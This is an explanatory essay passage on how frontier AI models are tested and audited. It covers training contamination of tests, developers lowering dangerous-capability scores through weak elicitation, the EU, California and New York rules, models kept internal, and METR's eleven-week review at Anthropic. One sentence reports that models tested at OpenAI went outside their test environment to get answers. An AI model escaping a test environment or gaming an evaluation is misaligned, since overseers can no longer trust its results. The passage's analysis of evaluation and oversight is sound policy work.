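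A log of test runs would still miss most of a test's indirect influence on training. A researcher who has read the blackmail scenario does not need to run the test to write training examples about an assistant that faces a shutdown. Anthropic created its look-alike dataset openly and deliberately, but doing so would have left no entry in the log. A less deliberate case would be an engineer who adds more examples of honesty to the training data after hearing that a model did badly on deception.

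Training and tests can also draw on the same ideas, even if nobody trains on the tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose their traits from recurring concerns in alignment research, and the same concerns motivate many of the evaluations they used. This is not improper, but a log showing that nobody had trained on those evaluations would not prove that the training and the tests were independent. Publishing a test can also bring it into the training data of later models. Kutasov and colleagues could be sure that their experimental models had not been trained on the blackmail scenario because Anthropic had trained the base models before describing it publicly, but later models may have been trained on text about it.

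A fuller log would also record who wrote each training dataset and which tests they had seen. This would catch Anthropic's look-alike dilemmas, but only if staff remembered what had influenced them. Outsiders would also need someone independent to inspect the log, as with OpenAI's copy of FrontierMath. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic completed a checklist of assurances and answered questions about its training, but METR could not publish the checklist responses.

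A company can reduce indirect influence by keeping the people who train a model separate from the people who test it. Google DeepMind (2026) has gone further in a pilot with outside evaluators, in which Google cannot see the test prompts. This separation creates a problem when a model fails, because developers will not know what to fix if the testers report only the failure, but a detailed description would let them train on similar cases.

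## Outside testing of frontier models: contracts, audits and laws

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Some also measure how much the model could speed up AI research. Developers run most of these tests, as they do the alignment tests they hold out of training, but governments and independent evaluators also run some. A developer gains from a high score on the leaderboards described earlier, but may find a low score more convenient on a dangerous-capability test, because a high one can oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release.

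### When a low score is convenient

A developer describes a level of ability it would consider dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help with a pathogen. Testers then choose tasks that represent this level and try to get the model to complete them, which is called elicitation. They may use a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, train it on similar tasks, give it tools, and let it make many long attempts. If the model still falls well short, the developer concludes that it is below the dangerous level.

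That conclusion depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts. Testers who make ten attempts have a 60 percent chance of seeing no success. A criminal who can make 50 attempts and recognise a working answer has a 92 percent chance of getting one. Ten failures in ten attempts rule out only success rates above about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out rates above 1 percent takes about 300 attempts without a success.

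A company can therefore get a reassuring result without falsifying anything, by stopping early, leaving the refusals in place or using a poor harness. This is gaming in reverse, since it lowers the reported danger without changing the real danger. It doesn't have to be deliberate, because a team that hopes for a low score has little reason to keep looking for a better prompt.

Some use controls work against their purpose when a developer wants a low score. A cap on attempts, which restrains developers who want a high score, gives this developer an excuse to stop. Keeping the tasks secret prevents outsiders from showing that the model can do better. Logging still helps, because a reader who knows how many attempts the testers made, and with what tools, can judge how much a failure means. A success needs less explanation, since a higher score is enough to refute a low one, though an outside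 tester needs the right version of the model and enough time to get it.

In July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI went outside the test environment to get answers, so models as well as developers may game tests.

### Who runs the tests

Developers have the most access to their models and do most of the testing. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said they based decisions on internal evaluations, such as deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, user logs and user feedback, rather than on published benchmarks. Five people recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts cannot represent the industry, and they worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, not weapons. But their accounts are consistent with company release reports, where outsiders see one set of tests and the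 company relies partly on another.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. In an answer of 3 December 2026, a minister said that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Three months earlier, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Both statements can be true, because a voluntary programme can cover most leading models and still miss an important one.

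Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the White House recently had CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A government that wants its country's companies to lead may also prefer a reassuring result.

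The best-known independent evaluator is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and works with the British institute and the European Union's AI Office. METR depends on the companies for access, and they also give it free use of their models for some of its research.

### What the rules reveal

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. A Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply.

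Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it. They choose their own tests, but must bring out the model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods that match what a capable misuser could do, which addresses weak elicitation. They must look for qualified outside evaluators, but may go without if they can't find any or if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The report contains test results and samples of the model's answers, but the Code doesn't require a list of every run. The public gets a summary at most. The Commission can demand access to a model and test it itself.

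California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The company chooses the tests and need not involve outsiders. It may remove trade secrets if it describes the kind of information removed and keeps the original for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It sets no standard for how hard a company must try to elicit a capability, so a company that made 30 attempts and one that made 3,000 could both comply.

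New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, which is the closest any of these laws came to requiring a log. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. New York will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York is also creating an office to oversee developers.

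| Regime | Trigger | Who chooses the tests | All runs disclosed? | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Training above 10^25 operations; report due by release | Developer, plus outside evaluators with exceptions | No | Most details, except to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a model above 10^26 operations | Developer | No | Unreported runs, elicitation effort, redacted material |
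| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely as in California | Developer | No | Largely as in California |
| Government testing by agreement | Developer submits a model | Institute, within the access it gets | No | Models that developers withhold, and most results |

None of these rules would reveal to the public how many tests a developer tried before choosing which to report. The thresholds are also based on computing power, so a developer that trains an equally capable model more efficiently could fall below them.

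The US government has so far preferred agreements to regulation. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary commitments. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice-president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. The accord provides for internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

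The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor could see more than any of the laws require a company to publish, but only if its contract gives it that access. In Britain, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government in a September letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering new laws (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

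### Models that only staff use

Duties that begin when a company releases a model may not apply to a model it uses only internally. Such a model can still cause harm, since employees may use it to write software, run experiments or train its successor.

SB 53 partly covers models used only inside the company. Developers don't have to publish the law's release report for these models, because it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. But large developers must publish how they manage the risks of internal use. They must also send California's emergency-services office a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public does not receive these summaries. The EU's position is less clear. A recital to the AI Act excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided these processes are not essential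 to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue either way about whether this exclusion covers a model that writes most of the code for its products.

The question became pressing in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. A parliamentary question tabled on 30 November, which prompted the minister's answer on testing, refers to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model.

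According to Mills, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, OpenAI said that a model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review comes when the laws mostly require nothing specific. But it is OpenAI's own requirement, so outsiders cannot tell how often models fail the first review or how many versions the company tried before one passed.

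These reports do not show that companies keep models internal to avoid testing. The employees gave safety as the reason, and a company gives up revenue by not releasing its best model. The lost revenue should limit how often companies avoid testing this way, but it may be shrinking. Mills describes one option in which companies keep the model in-house and sell science, mathematics and business products that rely on it. A company could then earn money from a model that no customer, and perhaps no outside tester, had used directly.

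### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Since 2025, METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, under terms that have changed considerably. After the first review, METR wrote that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but did neither.

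By then Anthropic had announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, that the team had six people, with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

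The first large product of this deeper access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The incentive is similar to that in testing whether a model can make a weapon, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

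METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models but, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. It could therefore check Anthropic's analysis of its own results, but not whether a different test would have produced different ones. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times the old rate would not have surprised them. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

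Including other developers' models in the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. So even an evaluator inside the company had to allow for over-optimisation at other companies, which it could not measure.

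Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding scores from recent internal models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That difference is well within the margin of error. The internal models were more useful for showing that the faster pace had continued. With public models alone, a reader could explain the rise as a single jump caused by one unusually good model.

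#### How the public and private reports differed

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, who compares the two versions, the private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

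METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

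The public wording may have been literally accurate. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration in October came from AI. If the overall rate had doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. But a reader of the public report could not have known how close the company's estimate was to two, or how uncertain it was. A log of test runs would not have revealed this, because the difference arose in how Anthropic summarised its evidence. METR could see it because it had both versions.

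#### What readers could not check

METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where a redaction affected them, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The shallower October review had no redactions, presumably because METR had seen much less that Anthropic would want to keep confidential.

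The British House of Commons business committee then asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

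Byrne's distinction is a good one. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research could intensify the race that worries METR. But that reason applies to competitors, and a parliamentary committee is not one. A second evaluator could also read the evidence in confidence and report whether it reached the same conclusion. This would test METR's judgement without publishing anything sensitive.

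### From single reviews to regular audits

METR made its assessment under an agreement with one company about one question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes making such work routine. Auditors would use non-public information to check companies' claims about safety and security, and would judge the companies' practices against outside standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI, and would examine the whole company, including models that only staff use.

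The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much auditors take on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers, and want the leading companies to reach Level 2 soon. Level 2 requires more access and relies less on the company's own statements. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

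Auditors could set their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the company's choices, and would protect those criteria from gaming. Standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. An audit's conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, since a new version of a model can make an audit out of date within days. A company could not pass one audit and rely on the result for later models.

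The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has a more modest standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of an outside evaluation. METR's October review had little access, and Anthropic's veto limited its independence. The November assessment had much better access, but the public could see little of the evidence.

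One objection to auditing is its cost. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks. If each of the four kinds of risk in the auditing proposal needed the same effort, auditing one company would take about 110 person-weeks, and auditing the six signatories of the White House accord would take about 660, or 14 people working for a year. These companies can easily afford that. It is harder to find enough people who understand frontier models and don't work for a developer, and regular audits would need them continually. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the number of auditors must grow quickly without losing quality, and warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

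Giving more outsiders access also creates more places from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. These incidents support having evaluators work on site, as at Anthropic, where they use the company's hardware and the data need not leave.

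Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the auditors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and companies find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra also doubts that "verifying" companies' claims about losing control of AI is the right first step, because the claims are still too vague to confirm or refute. On this view, investigators should first produce better evidence. METR's November assessment produced some, but the redactions kept outsiders from using much of the result.

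Capture is harder to rule out. An evaluator that depends on a company for access or fees may soften its findings to keep them. METR's record offers some evidence against this. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. But one evaluator's record is weak evidence of how firms competing for paid audits would behave. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

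They also want a body like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the same problem with the White House accord, asking who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from an accreditation rule. Many of the proposal's contributors likewise work for organisations that evaluate AI companies. Their interest is a reason to have someone other than the auditors write the accreditation rules, though it does not make the proposal wrong.
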